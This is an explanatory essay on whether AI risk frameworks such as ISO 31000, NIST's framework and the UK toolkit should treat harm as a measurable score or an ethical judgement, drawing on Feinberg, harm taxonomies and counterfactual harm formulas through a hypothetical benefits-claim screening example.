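# Should AI Risk Frameworks Treat Harm as an Ethical Judgement or a Measurable Quantity?

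## How AI risk frameworks handle harm, and what is in dispute

An AI risk framework is a set of instructions for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. It covers how to identify the harms a system could cause, judge their seriousness, respond to them and monitor them afterwards. Standards bodies, governments and companies have written these frameworks, and most treat harm roughly as a measurable quantity. Staff score each possible harm, take steps to lower the score, and track numbers that should show whether those steps work.

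Harm, in the broad sense, is a setback to someone's interests, such as health, income, liberty or standing. Critics of treating harm as a measurable quantity argue that what counts as a harm, how bad it is and how much of it one party may impose on another are ethical questions. In their view, people settle such questions by giving reasons to one another, and those who would bear the harm should take part.

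In a hypothetical case, a city uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 300 contain serious errors. The tool flags 500 claims, which staff hold for checking, but only 100 of them contain serious errors. The other 400 are sound, and the people who made them wait an extra four weeks for their money. So one flag in five is right, 200 claims with serious errors go through unnoticed, and about 4 per cent of people with sound claims face a delay. Arithmetic gives these figures, but it can't determine whether the city should keep using the tool.

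### The risk management cycle

The common template is ISO 31000, a guideline that ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, wrote for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition at the committee-draft stage. The definitions sit in a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full. Applied to the benefits office, the cycle runs like this:

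1. Set the scope and criteria. The city decides which system and which effects it will look at, and writes down the terms on which it will later judge a risk to be significant. An acceptance criterion, the rule for how much remaining risk is tolerable, belongs here.
2. Identify. Staff look for hazards, meaning sources of potential harm. The tool's false flags are one.
3. Analyse. Staff work out the level of each risk by combining its consequences with its likelihood. The vocabulary allows words or numbers for both.
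4. Evaluate. Staff compare the result with the criteria and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Treat. The city can drop the activity, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk through insurance, or knowingly keep it. A control is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a human check or a one-week limit on holding a claim. Residual risk is whatever remains afterwards, including risks that nobody has spotted.
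6. Monitor and review. Staff follow indicators, numbers that show how a system or organisation is doing, such as the monthly count of held claims. Key risk indicators and key control indicators are specialised kinds. The findings feed back into the earlier steps.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys what remains unsolved in managing the risks of general-purpose AI systems. It points out that the first step, planning, determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the organisation engages and how it will recognise failure. A city that defines success as money saved on erroneous payments has made many of these choices before it measures anything.

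Teams using the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), for example, rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A chance above 80 per cent scores 5 for likelihood. They record the product, at most 25, in a workbook and compare it with the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount and type of risk it is willing to take.

NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework divides similar work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and oversight, and applies throughout. Map covers establishing context and identifying risks, Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers prioritising and responding to them.

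A framework can be "risk-based" without being "quantified", though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares NIST's approach, which relies on context and measurement, with ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which organisations can be certified, governs how a company runs its AI processes and leaves the meaning of "high risk" to context, contract or law. The AI Act mostly sorts systems by whether their intended purpose appears on a list, which includes essential services, rather than by estimates of probability and severity. Legislators did much of the evaluating when they drew up that list. Under an amendment agreed in May 2026, the duties for stand-alone systems on the list apply from December 2027.

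### Risk to whom?

The field uses two definitions of risk. ISO 31000 and its vocabulary define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Under the first definition, what counts as a risk depends on whose objectives are used. If the city's objective is to pay out less money in error, the 400 delayed claimants barely count. They count more if prompt payment is also an objective, or if enough of them complain, sue or talk to a newspaper. The UK government similarly defines a risk as a future event that affects "your objectives", where "you" are the project team, although its long list of questions also covers who else the system affects.

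The difference matters in practice at the treatment step. If the city insures itself against lawsuits, its own risk falls, but the claimants wait as long as before. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" instead of ISO's "treatment" to exclude options that do not reduce harm, such as transferring or accepting a risk. The UK government's suggestions for poor accuracy include making end users aware that they rely on the outputs at their own risk, which it correctly classifies as "transference".

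The ISO vocabulary reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards does link objectives, in a note, to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, meaning anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. A city could therefore write claimants' interests into its objectives, but the city would decide whether and how to do so. According to the same vocabulary, a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another, which applies to the benefits office and its claimants.

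ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts with the person who might get hurt. Ziosi and colleagues give it priority for the most capable AI systems, where they see protecting life and physical integrity as the main aim. But the guide limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. That may cover a claimant who skips medication during the four weeks, but probably not one who falls behind on the rent. NIST's description of harm is broader, covering negative impacts on individuals, groups, communities and society, and leaves the user to decide which impacts count.

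Neither definition guarantees that a four-week delay will count. Under ISO 31000, it depends on what the organisation wants, and under Guide 51, it depends on whether the delay produces a recognised kind of damage. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the delay matters.

### Measurement or deliberation

*AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) was an early paper to present AI policymakers with the choice between measuring risk and deliberating about it. Budish reviewed more than 35 prominent sets of AI principles. Nearly a third made risk central, but none adequately explained how to define or measure it under uncertainty. This vagueness concealed two older traditions of dealing with risk. In the quantified tradition, scientists establish how large a risk is, and politicians then decide what to do about it. This requires believing that science can quantify almost all risk and that scientists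 can do so without taking a political or social position. Proponents of the qualitative tradition reject both beliefs. They still use science, but they involve a wider range of people, accept evidence that is not numerical, and have the participants reason their way to a decision.

The two traditions came into conflict in a trade dispute in the 1990s. The United States challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban. According to Budish, the panel regarded risk assessment as a scientific examination of data and left social value judgements to a later phase. On appeal, the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was improper but disagreed with the panel's reasoning. It held that an assessment could include factors that cannot be studied with laboratory methods, and that the relevant risk included risk "in human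 societies as they actually exist".

The case for measurement is stronger than its critics tend to admit. A city that does not count its delayed claims cannot tell whether this year was worse than last year, whether another supplier's tool would delay fewer people, or whether a promised repair had any effect. An auditor needs a figure that a second auditor can reproduce. Budish concedes much of this, acknowledging that quantified standards should give the same answer in different places, let companies find out in advance which rules they face, and make it harder for officials to disguise other motives, such as shielding local producers, as concern for safety. People who measure harm also don't have to pretend to be certain. In a report Budish quotes, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, acknowledges that many probability estimates are subjective but defends them because they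 are explicit, so outsiders can challenge them and anyone can revise them when new information arrives.

There is a moral argument for measuring harm as well as a managerial one. In a discussion, the claimant with an articulate advocate gets a hearing, but the decision-maker may learn about the other 399 only from a number.

The opposing view is that evaluating harm is itself ethical deliberation, which numbers can inform but not replace. Budish relies on a passage from a 1996 report that Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the US National Research Council. They argued that analysis can in principle identify the option with the fewest deaths, cancers or lost workdays, but cannot determine whether cancers should matter more than workdays, or whether a lower total should matter more than a fairer distribution.

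Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that multiplying probability by impact presupposes a view of which outcomes are undesirable. It also presupposes a common scale, which may not exist for some pairs of bad outcomes. Fry gives the example of a regulator who must compare a loss of biodiversity with poverty, and who will rank them from a particular position in society. Fry worries that the ranking then reflects the outlook of whoever had the power to make it, while looking like a calculation.

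Deliberation with claimants also provides information that the tool's logs don't contain, such as what four weeks without money leads to. Even someone convinced that harm should be measured therefore has a reason to consult them.

Budish acknowledges that this approach brings delay, unpredictability, some opacity, and different verdicts in different countries. People without training or resources struggle to take part, so an open invitation may reproduce existing inequalities of power. Budish accepts these drawbacks as necessary for judging uncertain technologies honestly.

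Deliberation may give up less consistency than it seems to, because measurement can also be inconsistent. Fry cites research on food inspection in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which found that inspectors working under the same EU rules used very different scoring methods and reached correspondingly different evaluations. A defender of measurement can reply that the remedy is to agree on a method, and that the sciences of food hazards already have a solid body of shared knowledge. This reply is reasonable for bacteria, but less convincing for how much weight to give the size and characteristics of the population at risk, where agreeing on a method partly means agreeing on values.

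Budish expected AI governance to come to rely on numbers by default, because companies measure success with key performance indicators and programmers need definite instructions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had presented 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and a programmer who wants a "fair" system has to choose among them. The UK's two five-point scales fit Budish's prediction, but the AI Act's lists fit it less well.

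Budish also makes the choice sound starker than it is. Stern and Fineberg held that risk analysis can be qualitative as well as quantitative, and Budish ends by asking for systems that respect both. Much of the supporting evidence is argument and precedent from nanotechnology, food and the environment. It shows that experienced people in those fields came to distrust pure quantification, but not that deliberative bodies reached better decisions.

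### Three claims that travel together

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims as one: that nobody can measure harm, that measuring it requires value judgements, and that measuring it does not determine what to do.

The boldest claim, that nobody can measure harm, is false in general. The city can count 400 delays of four weeks. Those delays are only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for hardship that nobody has measured directly, but the city could also survey missed rent and unpaid bills. The claim does hold in some cases. Fry argues that for some new AI systems neither the harms nor their probabilities are known, so calling them "risks" implies a calculation nobody can perform. Research can sometimes fill those gaps in knowledge. Critics also have reason not to press the claim too hard, because much of their evidence is numerical. For example, Budish illustrates how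 a system can treat populations unequally by citing a journalistic investigation of racial disparities in the risk scores used in criminal justice.

The claim that measurement involves value judgements is much harder to dispute. Suppose a claimant pays £60 in overdraft charges while waiting for a delayed payment. In the UK government's impact table, a delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service scores 5, "catastrophic", while a cost to citizens of less than £1,000 scores 1, "negligible". Where a risk has several outcomes, the team may weight them or take the highest score. With a likelihood of 5, the same facts therefore give 25 out of 25 if the team takes the highest score and 15 if it weights the two equally. The toolkit also classes equity and fairness as non-quantifiable, but provides a scale for them from 1, "no change", to 5, "severe negative impact".

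A harm score can still be useful even though it depends on value judgements. A £1,000 threshold is one such judgement, but a claimant who can see it can argue that it should be £50 for someone living on benefits. Defenders of measurement can therefore accept that the score depends on values and ask only that accountable people set those values openly and in advance. Critics reply that these people are seldom the claimants who have to wait for payment.

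Another claim is that measurement does not settle the decision. Even if everyone agreed on exactly how bad a four-week delay is, the city would still have to decide whether catching 100 serious errors justifies imposing 400 such delays on people who did nothing wrong, and whether it owes them anything in return. Most defenders of measurement accept this. The trade panel in the hormone case reserved value judgements for the political phase. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society". OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, says risk evaluation combines an assessment with policy considerations, which can include public perception and societal concerns.

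In principle, then, little dispute remains on that point, but much remains in practice, because a manager with a score of 15 and a threshold of 16 may feel that the decision has already been made. The OECD report that Budish quotes describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The deeper disagreement is over how much the judgements made in measuring harm affect the result, and whether officials may make them alone. Before the city counts anything, for example, someone must decide whether to list a four-week wait as a harm.

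## Deciding what counts as a harm

Writers on AI harm seldom define "harm", and those who do mostly borrow from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg asked which conduct the criminal law may forbid. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) sets out his account and applies it to automated systems.

Feinberg described harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". People have an interest in something when they are better or worse off depending on how it fares. Feinberg's examples include physical integrity and a tolerable environment. The account is comparative, because harm depends on whether someone ended up worse off than they would have been otherwise. An unpleasant experience is not necessarily a harm. If a claimant feels insulted by a curt letter from the benefits office, Feinberg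 would class that as a hurt or an offence, whereas a claimant who cannot pay the rent because the money is late has suffered a setback to an interest.

### Harms and wrongs

Feinberg separated harming people from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. An attacker injured when the victim fights back is harmed but not wronged. Diberardino and colleagues argue that most writing on algorithms fails to distinguish the two, and so overlooks cases where one occurs without the other.

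Their main example of harm without wrong is an employee whom an automated system picks for redundancy on justifiable grounds. Losing the job may harm the employee greatly, but the employer has not acted unjustly. Similar cases arise in medicine, such as when a cancer-screening tool gives a false negative even though doctors used it in line with the evidence.

They adapt an example from the ethicist John Banja to show that a person can be wronged without being harmed. A hiring algorithm at Company A rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group. The applicant disliked Company A, would have turned the job down, and happily accepts an offer from Company B. The applicant is no worse off, but Company A has still discriminated.

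The city's benefits office could cause a setback without an injustice, or the reverse. Suppose the tool flags a valid claim because the claimant's income changed sharply, and he waits four weeks even though staff check it as fast as they can. That is a setback, though arguably not an injustice. Now suppose the tool flags another claimant because of her nationality, and a clerk clears the flag before her payment is due. She loses nothing and may never find out, but the city has wronged her. A log of late payments would include the first claimant and omit the second.

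The distinction affects what the city owes. A wrong violates something a person was entitled to, whereas a harm does not automatically give them a claim against anyone. Diberardino and colleagues therefore think that describing injustices only as "harms" understates the duties of companies and regulators. They advise designers not to build a system they can reasonably expect to wrong people, and to reduce foreseeable, systematic harms in the systems they do build. In a risk workbook, an expected wrong would then be a reason to stop, whatever its score.

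Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm for assigning extra hospital care was biased against Black patients because it used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how sick the patient was. Diberardino and colleagues push the idea of a wrong quite far by holding that the algorithm also wronged the white patients, who gained from it. It is hard to see what anyone owed those patients and failed to give them. People who accept the distinction between harms and wrongs can still disagree about who was wronged.

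### Measuring harms, judging wrongs

The distinction between harms and wrongs suggests a compromise between the two sides. If harm is not a moral notion, analysts could measure harms and leave others to debate which of them are wrongs. The philosopher Ben Bradley, on whom Diberardino and colleagues draw, partly supports this. Earthquakes harm people, and we can count the injured without deciding whether anything unjust happened. Bradley concludes that an account of harm should not presuppose wrongdoing.

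People who disagree bitterly about whether the city should use the tool can often still agree that 400 claimants got their money four weeks late and that some of them missed a rent payment. But saying that someone is worse off is an evaluation, even if it blames nobody, because it relies on some view of what is good or bad for people. Feinberg's account leaves much of that view open.

People can have a stake in almost anything, from how long a claim takes to whether a person or software reads it. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge that when a stake looks unreasonable to others, those others struggle to say whether a setback to it is a real harm. They suggest that setbacks to "idiosyncratically subjective interests" are less urgent for designers. But somebody has to decide which interests are idiosyncratic, and a designer who is comfortable with automated decisions may too quickly dismiss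 a claimant who minds that software read her claim. Diberardino and colleagues also hold that an offence becomes a harm only if taking offence is reasonable, which puts a value judgement back into a concept they present as non-normative.

People often adjust what they want to what they can get, and these adaptive preferences cause a different difficulty. A claimant who has dealt with late payments all her adult life may say in a survey that the delay caused no problems, because she long ago stopped expecting to heat her flat at the end of the month. If the city accepts such answers, the people with the lowest expectations will appear to suffer the least. If an analyst overrules her on the ground that a cold flat is bad for anyone, the analyst's idea of a decent life replaces hers. Both options rest on a value judgement, which a larger survey would not remove.

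The comparison also needs a baseline. Suppose that before the city bought the tool, staff backlogs delayed 600 sound claims a year by four weeks. The tool leaves fewer people worse off than those backlogs did, but it still harms 400 people compared with paying everyone on the due date. Philosophers discuss a related puzzle, the pre-emption problem, in which one harm prevents a greater one. If the bank's computers would have lost a payment for six weeks had the city sent it on time, the city's four-week hold doesn't count as a harm when compared with what would otherwise have happened. Researchers have proposed formal causal definitions for such comparisons, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

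The city can still measure harm by listing missed rent, unpaid bills and skipped medicine as harms, taking the due date as its baseline, and counting the cases. It makes its value judgements when it chooses the list and the baseline.

Diberardino and colleagues want a wide range of people to help make those judgements, because those who live with a technology often understand its effects best. Their example is digital vaccine passports, which look harmless to a designer who has never had reason to distrust doctors. Some people in communities with a history of medical abuse have refused vaccination because of that history, and a passport requirement would exclude them. The argument is persuasive where outsiders lack the relevant experience. It is weaker where people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, since the claimant who no longer expects a warm flat may not mention the cold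 in a meeting either.

### Is harm a "thick" concept?

A deeper objection to the truce is that "harm" seems to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", a term that Bernard Williams brought into ethics in the 1980s. "Cruel" is a standard example, because it both describes how someone behaved and condemns it. Similarly, someone who calls the four-week delay a harm reports what happened to the claimants and also counts it against the delay.

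On this view, a description of harm is usable only if it includes an evaluation. A four-week wait for a benefit payment and a four-week wait for the city's newsletter may have the same cause, but only the first is a plausible harm. Telling them apart requires understanding why it is bad for people to go without money for food. A purely descriptive rule, such as "any delay of more than 24 hours", would count both as harms, and anyone correcting the rule would need that same understanding.

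In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, a study of the harms of forecasting, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) take a related position. They treat harm as a "cluster concept", so bound up with justice, rights, duties and consent that it is hard to define without begging the question. They provisionally define it as setting back an interest "unjustly or wrongly" and leave the meaning of those words to future research. Feinberg had earlier counted only wrongful setbacks to interests as harms when deciding what the criminal law may forbid.

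The number of people harmed depends on the definition. If any setback is a harm, the tool harmed 400 people. If only unjust setbacks count, it harmed either 400 people or nobody, and the city must decide whether the setbacks were unjust before it can report a number. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also provisionally treat imposing a risk as interchangeable with causing a harm. On that assumption, the count would rise to 9,700 if the screening was unjust, because everyone with a sound claim risked a false flag.

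Defenders of measurement can reply that description and evaluation can be separated more easily than this. An official can apply a published definition, such as "payment more than seven days late to a household with under £500 in savings", without sharing the values behind it, and a second official will reach the same total. Hospitals count injuries and illnesses, although both words imply that something is bad. If "harm" does express a judgement, it may only be that something is bad for a person, which leaves open whether anyone acted wrongly.

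The reply works for applying a definition but is weaker for writing or revising one. When people report damage that nobody anticipated, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, the existing definition may not settle whether it counts as a harm, and staff would then have to ask again what is bad for people.

### Three ways to draw up the list

One approach is to make a list of harms as complete as possible and test it against moral theory. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Five categories cover harms to systems such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies, and six cover harms to individuals. The paper also lists who or what can suffer harm, including the dead, animals and plants.

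Khan and Prithula concede that any such taxonomy "implicitly embeds value judgments about what counts as harm". To keep theirs from being arbitrary, they check each category against 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and the ethics of care. They record whether each theory condemns the harm directly, indirectly or only under some conditions, then convert these verdicts to numbers and average them. They report a "strong" consensus for nine categories and a "moderate" one for two, all statistically significant.

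The exercise has some value, since a category that both utilitarians and rights theorists recognise is harder to dismiss as one group's prejudice. But the statistics add very little. The averages imply that direct condemnation scores 3, indirect 2 and conditional 1, and the test results match a test of whether the average differs from zero. No pairing scored below 1, so the average was certain to be positive. The theories are also "a curated mix" rather than a random sample, so it is unclear what the significance levels refer to.

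The averages also depend on debatable verdicts. "Economic and corporate harm", which ranges from fraud to the loss of business data, averages 2.27 and counts as strong. "Financial or occupational harm" to individuals, which includes job loss and poverty and would presumably include a late benefit payment, averages 1.91 and counts as moderate. One reason for the gap is that Khan and Prithula judge that deontology condemns the corporate category directly but the personal one only conditionally. A deontologist could easily dispute that distinction.

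Another approach is to open the drafting to outsiders. In 2023 AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, invited anyone interested to help write a new taxonomy. More than 25 volunteers, among them journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which had nine types of harm and 69 sub-categories, and compares it with eight other taxonomies. Only four of the nine taxonomies, including the new one, covered environmental harm.

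The volunteers tested their drafts on real cases, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents between February and April 2024. When they disagreed about how to classify an incident, they discussed and revised the definitions. They tracked progress with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, and called it a "clear KPI". Measuring agreement is sensible because a low score can reveal a badly worded definition, but it does not show whether the list is right. A group could also raise its score by dropping a category on which people disagree for good reasons.

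Abercrombie and colleagues have an entry for the denial or loss of welfare benefits, while Khan and Prithula have only broader ones, such as loss of money and assets. The first group may have been more specific because it started from more than 1,500 documented incidents, but this method can easily miss harms that nobody has reported. Its open call also favours people with the time and interest to answer it, who may not be the people waiting for a benefit payment. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that "taxonomies are political projects". As of 2024, nobody outside the working group had tested their taxonomy.

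Both lists mix harms with wrongs. Khan and Prithula include "wrongful legal actions", and Abercrombie and colleagues define discrimination partly as "unfair" treatment. An organisation that wanted to measure first and judge later would have to separate these entries itself.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, start from responsibilities instead of a list of harms. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system will fail to meet an ethical responsibility to another. A stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by it.

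They developed this account partly in response to BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, which defines ethical risk as the probability of "ethical harm". Douglas and colleagues object that harm-based definitions can miss wrongs, such as reckless driving that hurts nobody. A forward-looking risk score would still register reckless driving, though, because it makes a crash more likely. Banja's job applicant is a harder case, since the rejection was wrong even though it did the applicant no harm. Relabelling every rights violation as a psychological or social harm would be one way around this, but Douglas and colleagues warn that it hides the cases where harms and wrongs differ.

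To apply their account, an organisation works out who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. For driverless taxis, the developer is accountable to passengers and other road users for how the vehicle operates. In the benefits office, the city decides and saves money, while claimants bear the delays and have no say. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who depend on others' decisions in this way are at risk of domination, and that the decision-makers are responsible for the risks they impose. The city's register might then include "we hold a payment without explaining why" or "nobody checks a flag within a week", whether or not a claimant loses money.

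This approach would count the woman flagged for her nationality as harmed, but not the cancer patient whose doctors did everything right and still got a false negative, because nobody failed in a responsibility. An organisation would therefore need a list of harms as well. It would also need agreement on who owes what to whom. Professional codes set out much of that for surgeons, but a city that buys screening software may have no such code. The approach is compatible with measurement, because once the city has settled its responsibilities, it can count how often it fails to meet them.

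### When a government changes the list

The American framework shows how politics can alter an official account of harm. NIST wrote version 1.0 through an open process that it describes as "consensus-driven", with workshops and public comments on successive drafts. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan. The new version had not appeared by August 2026, when NIST still described it as "in progress".

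A change of this kind requires no new finding about how much damage misinformation does, so it supports the critics' claim that values and power help determine what an official framework mentions. It does not show that harm is a matter of opinion, because whether a false story about polling stations kept people from voting is a question of fact, regardless of what NIST publishes.

The instruction does not prove that the original text was neutral either. Mentioning climate change was also a decision, and a supporter of the revision could argue that the first drafters had put their own politics into a technical document. Critics have a better argument about procedure, because the public could comment on the drafts of version 1.0 and give reasons for changing them, whereas the White House decided on these deletions in advance.

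The direct effect may be modest. The framework is voluntary, so a company can go on tracking misinformation. The framework could also still cover discrimination without references to diversity, equity and inclusion, because it separately lists fairness and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But organisations use such documents to decide what to record. If they stop recording misinformation, anyone who later wants to restore it to the framework will have less evidence of its effects.

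## Calculating how bad a harm is

Once a late payment is on the list of harms, the benefits office has to decide how serious it is. Most offices would pick a number from a five-point scale. Since 2022, computer scientists have also proposed formulas that calculate harm from a model of causes and effects. These are the most exact attempts so far to quantify harm.

### Comparing with what would have happened

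In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, which is close to Feinberg's, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 patients in 100 recover, so a system that compares only recovery rates would rate the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Of the 20 patients in 100 whom Treatment 2 kills, 10 would have recovered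 without treatment. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

For an action that led to outcome *y*, the formula is:

harm = the sum, over every possible *y\**, of P(*y\**) × max(0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*))

*y\** is an outcome the person might have had if the decision-maker had taken some default action instead, such as giving no treatment. P(*y\**) is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. U is a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the person. The "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been worse, which count as benefits. An analyst needs a causal model, a default action and a utility function to use the formula.

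Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the ordinary difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Per 100 patients, Treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and harms nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40 and harms 10, so benefit minus harm is 30 for both. A system must give harm extra weight to rank Treatment 1 higher. The researchers multiply the harm by a number the user chooses, which they call "harm aversion", and subtract the result.

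When the method was applied to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, raising harm aversion from 0 to 100 lowered the best daily dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. A dose below the usual optimum could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's average effect by only 2 per cent. Someone who compared only average improvements would miss this trade-off, which is a good argument for calculating harm.

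Researchers still use the approach. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "harm rate" as the proportion of people who are worse off under an action than they would have been under an alternative, even though the action is better on average. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that advises people. Such software harms someone if the person using it would have made a better decision about them without it. For example, it harms a claimant if a clerk would have approved their payment on time had the software not flagged it.

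### The benefits office under two defaults

Suppose each week of waiting costs a claimant one unit of utility. If the default is payment on the due date, the tool harms 400 people by four units each, or 1,600 units in total. (Adding up harm across people raises difficulties of its own.)

Now suppose the default is the old manual process, which delayed 600 claims. The amount of harm then depends on how many of the 400 would have waited anyway. If backlogs delayed claims at random, about 25 of them would have, so the tool harms about 375 people. If backlogs delayed the complicated claims, and the tool flags the same ones, perhaps all 400 would have waited and the tool harms nobody. The payment records would look the same in either case, with 600 delays before and 400 after.

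Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data alone cannot settle such questions, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) treats this as a reason for doubt, since analysts often cannot tell whether a treatment does more good than harm in this sense without strong assumptions that are untestable in principle. The city is better placed than a doctor because it could run the tool silently beside the manual process for a few months and see which of the flagged claims staff delayed anyway.

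The same paper uses an example from tuberculosis treatment to show that comparing options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. The problem is easy to reproduce with three hypothetical procedures for checking claims and three equally large groups of claimants:

| Wait in weeks | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Procedure B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Procedure C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

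Choosing A over B leaves one group worse off, while choosing B over A leaves two worse off, so A is less harmful than B. By the same count, B is less harmful than C, and C is less harmful than A. Fixing one procedure as the default removes this cycle, because each procedure then has a single score. But the default always ranks best, with no harm, and the order of the other two depends on which procedure the city chose as the default.

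That result is awkward for a city whose existing service is poor. If the manual process is the default, then by definition the 600 people who used to wait a month suffered no harm.

### Causes and default utilities

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that simple counterfactual comparison fails when one cause pre-empts another. They borrow an example from Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it clearly seems to have harmed him.

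Under their definition, an action or event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's outcome has a lower utility than a default utility, which is a level that the analyst sets to suit the context.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an event caused an outcome, the analyst imagines that the event did not happen, but may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is that he stays alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

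By this method, the city harmed the claimant whose bank would have lost her payment for six weeks if the city had sent it on time, provided that the default is payment on time. The bank did not actually lose anything. If that fact is held fixed, she would have had her money on the due date without the city's four-week hold, so the hold caused the delay. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which requires that the person would not in fact have ended up worse off under the alternative. The city did not strictly harm her, because without the hold she would have waited six weeks. It could therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified, much as a carmaker might if its driverless car injured a passenger by hitting a safety fence to avoid a worse crash.

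Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption, where one harmful act prevents another, by measuring harm along some causal paths and ignoring others. In one of their cases, a thief steals $1 and thereby stops another thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the first thief harmed the victim and may hesitate to say that the shooter harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that whether one person harmed another depends on whether the question is about direct or overall harm. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can choose the paths can tailor the result. The objection is fair, though Beckers and colleagues give modellers a similar freedom to choose the default utility.

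They illustrate why that choice matters with a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so there is no harm. The causes and the sums of money are the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues give a similar example of a woman who does not give a man a set of golf clubs. She merely fails to benefit him, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, in which case she harms him. They attribute the difference to whether she is ethically obliged to hand them over.

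Here, people trying to calculate harm are making the same point as the critics. Before either formula can produce a number, someone has to decide what the person could reasonably expect, which often depends on what others owed them. The benefit claimant is like the customer who has paid for the clubs, because the law entitles her to the money on a particular date. This is a strong legal and moral argument for taking the due date as the default, but it is not a measurement.

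### How the default changes the decision

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they later expanded, the same three researchers use their definition to measure the amount of harm. The harm is how far the person's actual utility falls below the default or the better outcome that the action prevented, whichever is lower. A diner who normally owes a $20 tip but has only $5 in cash harms the waiter by $4, not $19, if she leaves $1. If a computer failure meant the city could pay nobody for the first week, a four-week hold would count as three weeks of harm.

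The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can take medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery with a 90 per cent chance of curing her, with a utility of 1, and a 10 per cent chance of killing her, with a utility of 0. If full health is the default, the medication causes 0.5 units of harm and the surgery an expected 0.1, so the surgery is less harmful. If she has grown used to the medication and her present state is the default, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected 0.05, so the medication is less harmful.

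This flexibility brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. A city that has paid late for years could say that claimants are used to it, lower the default and report less harm. The definition from Beckers and colleagues allows habit to set the default, but does not require it.

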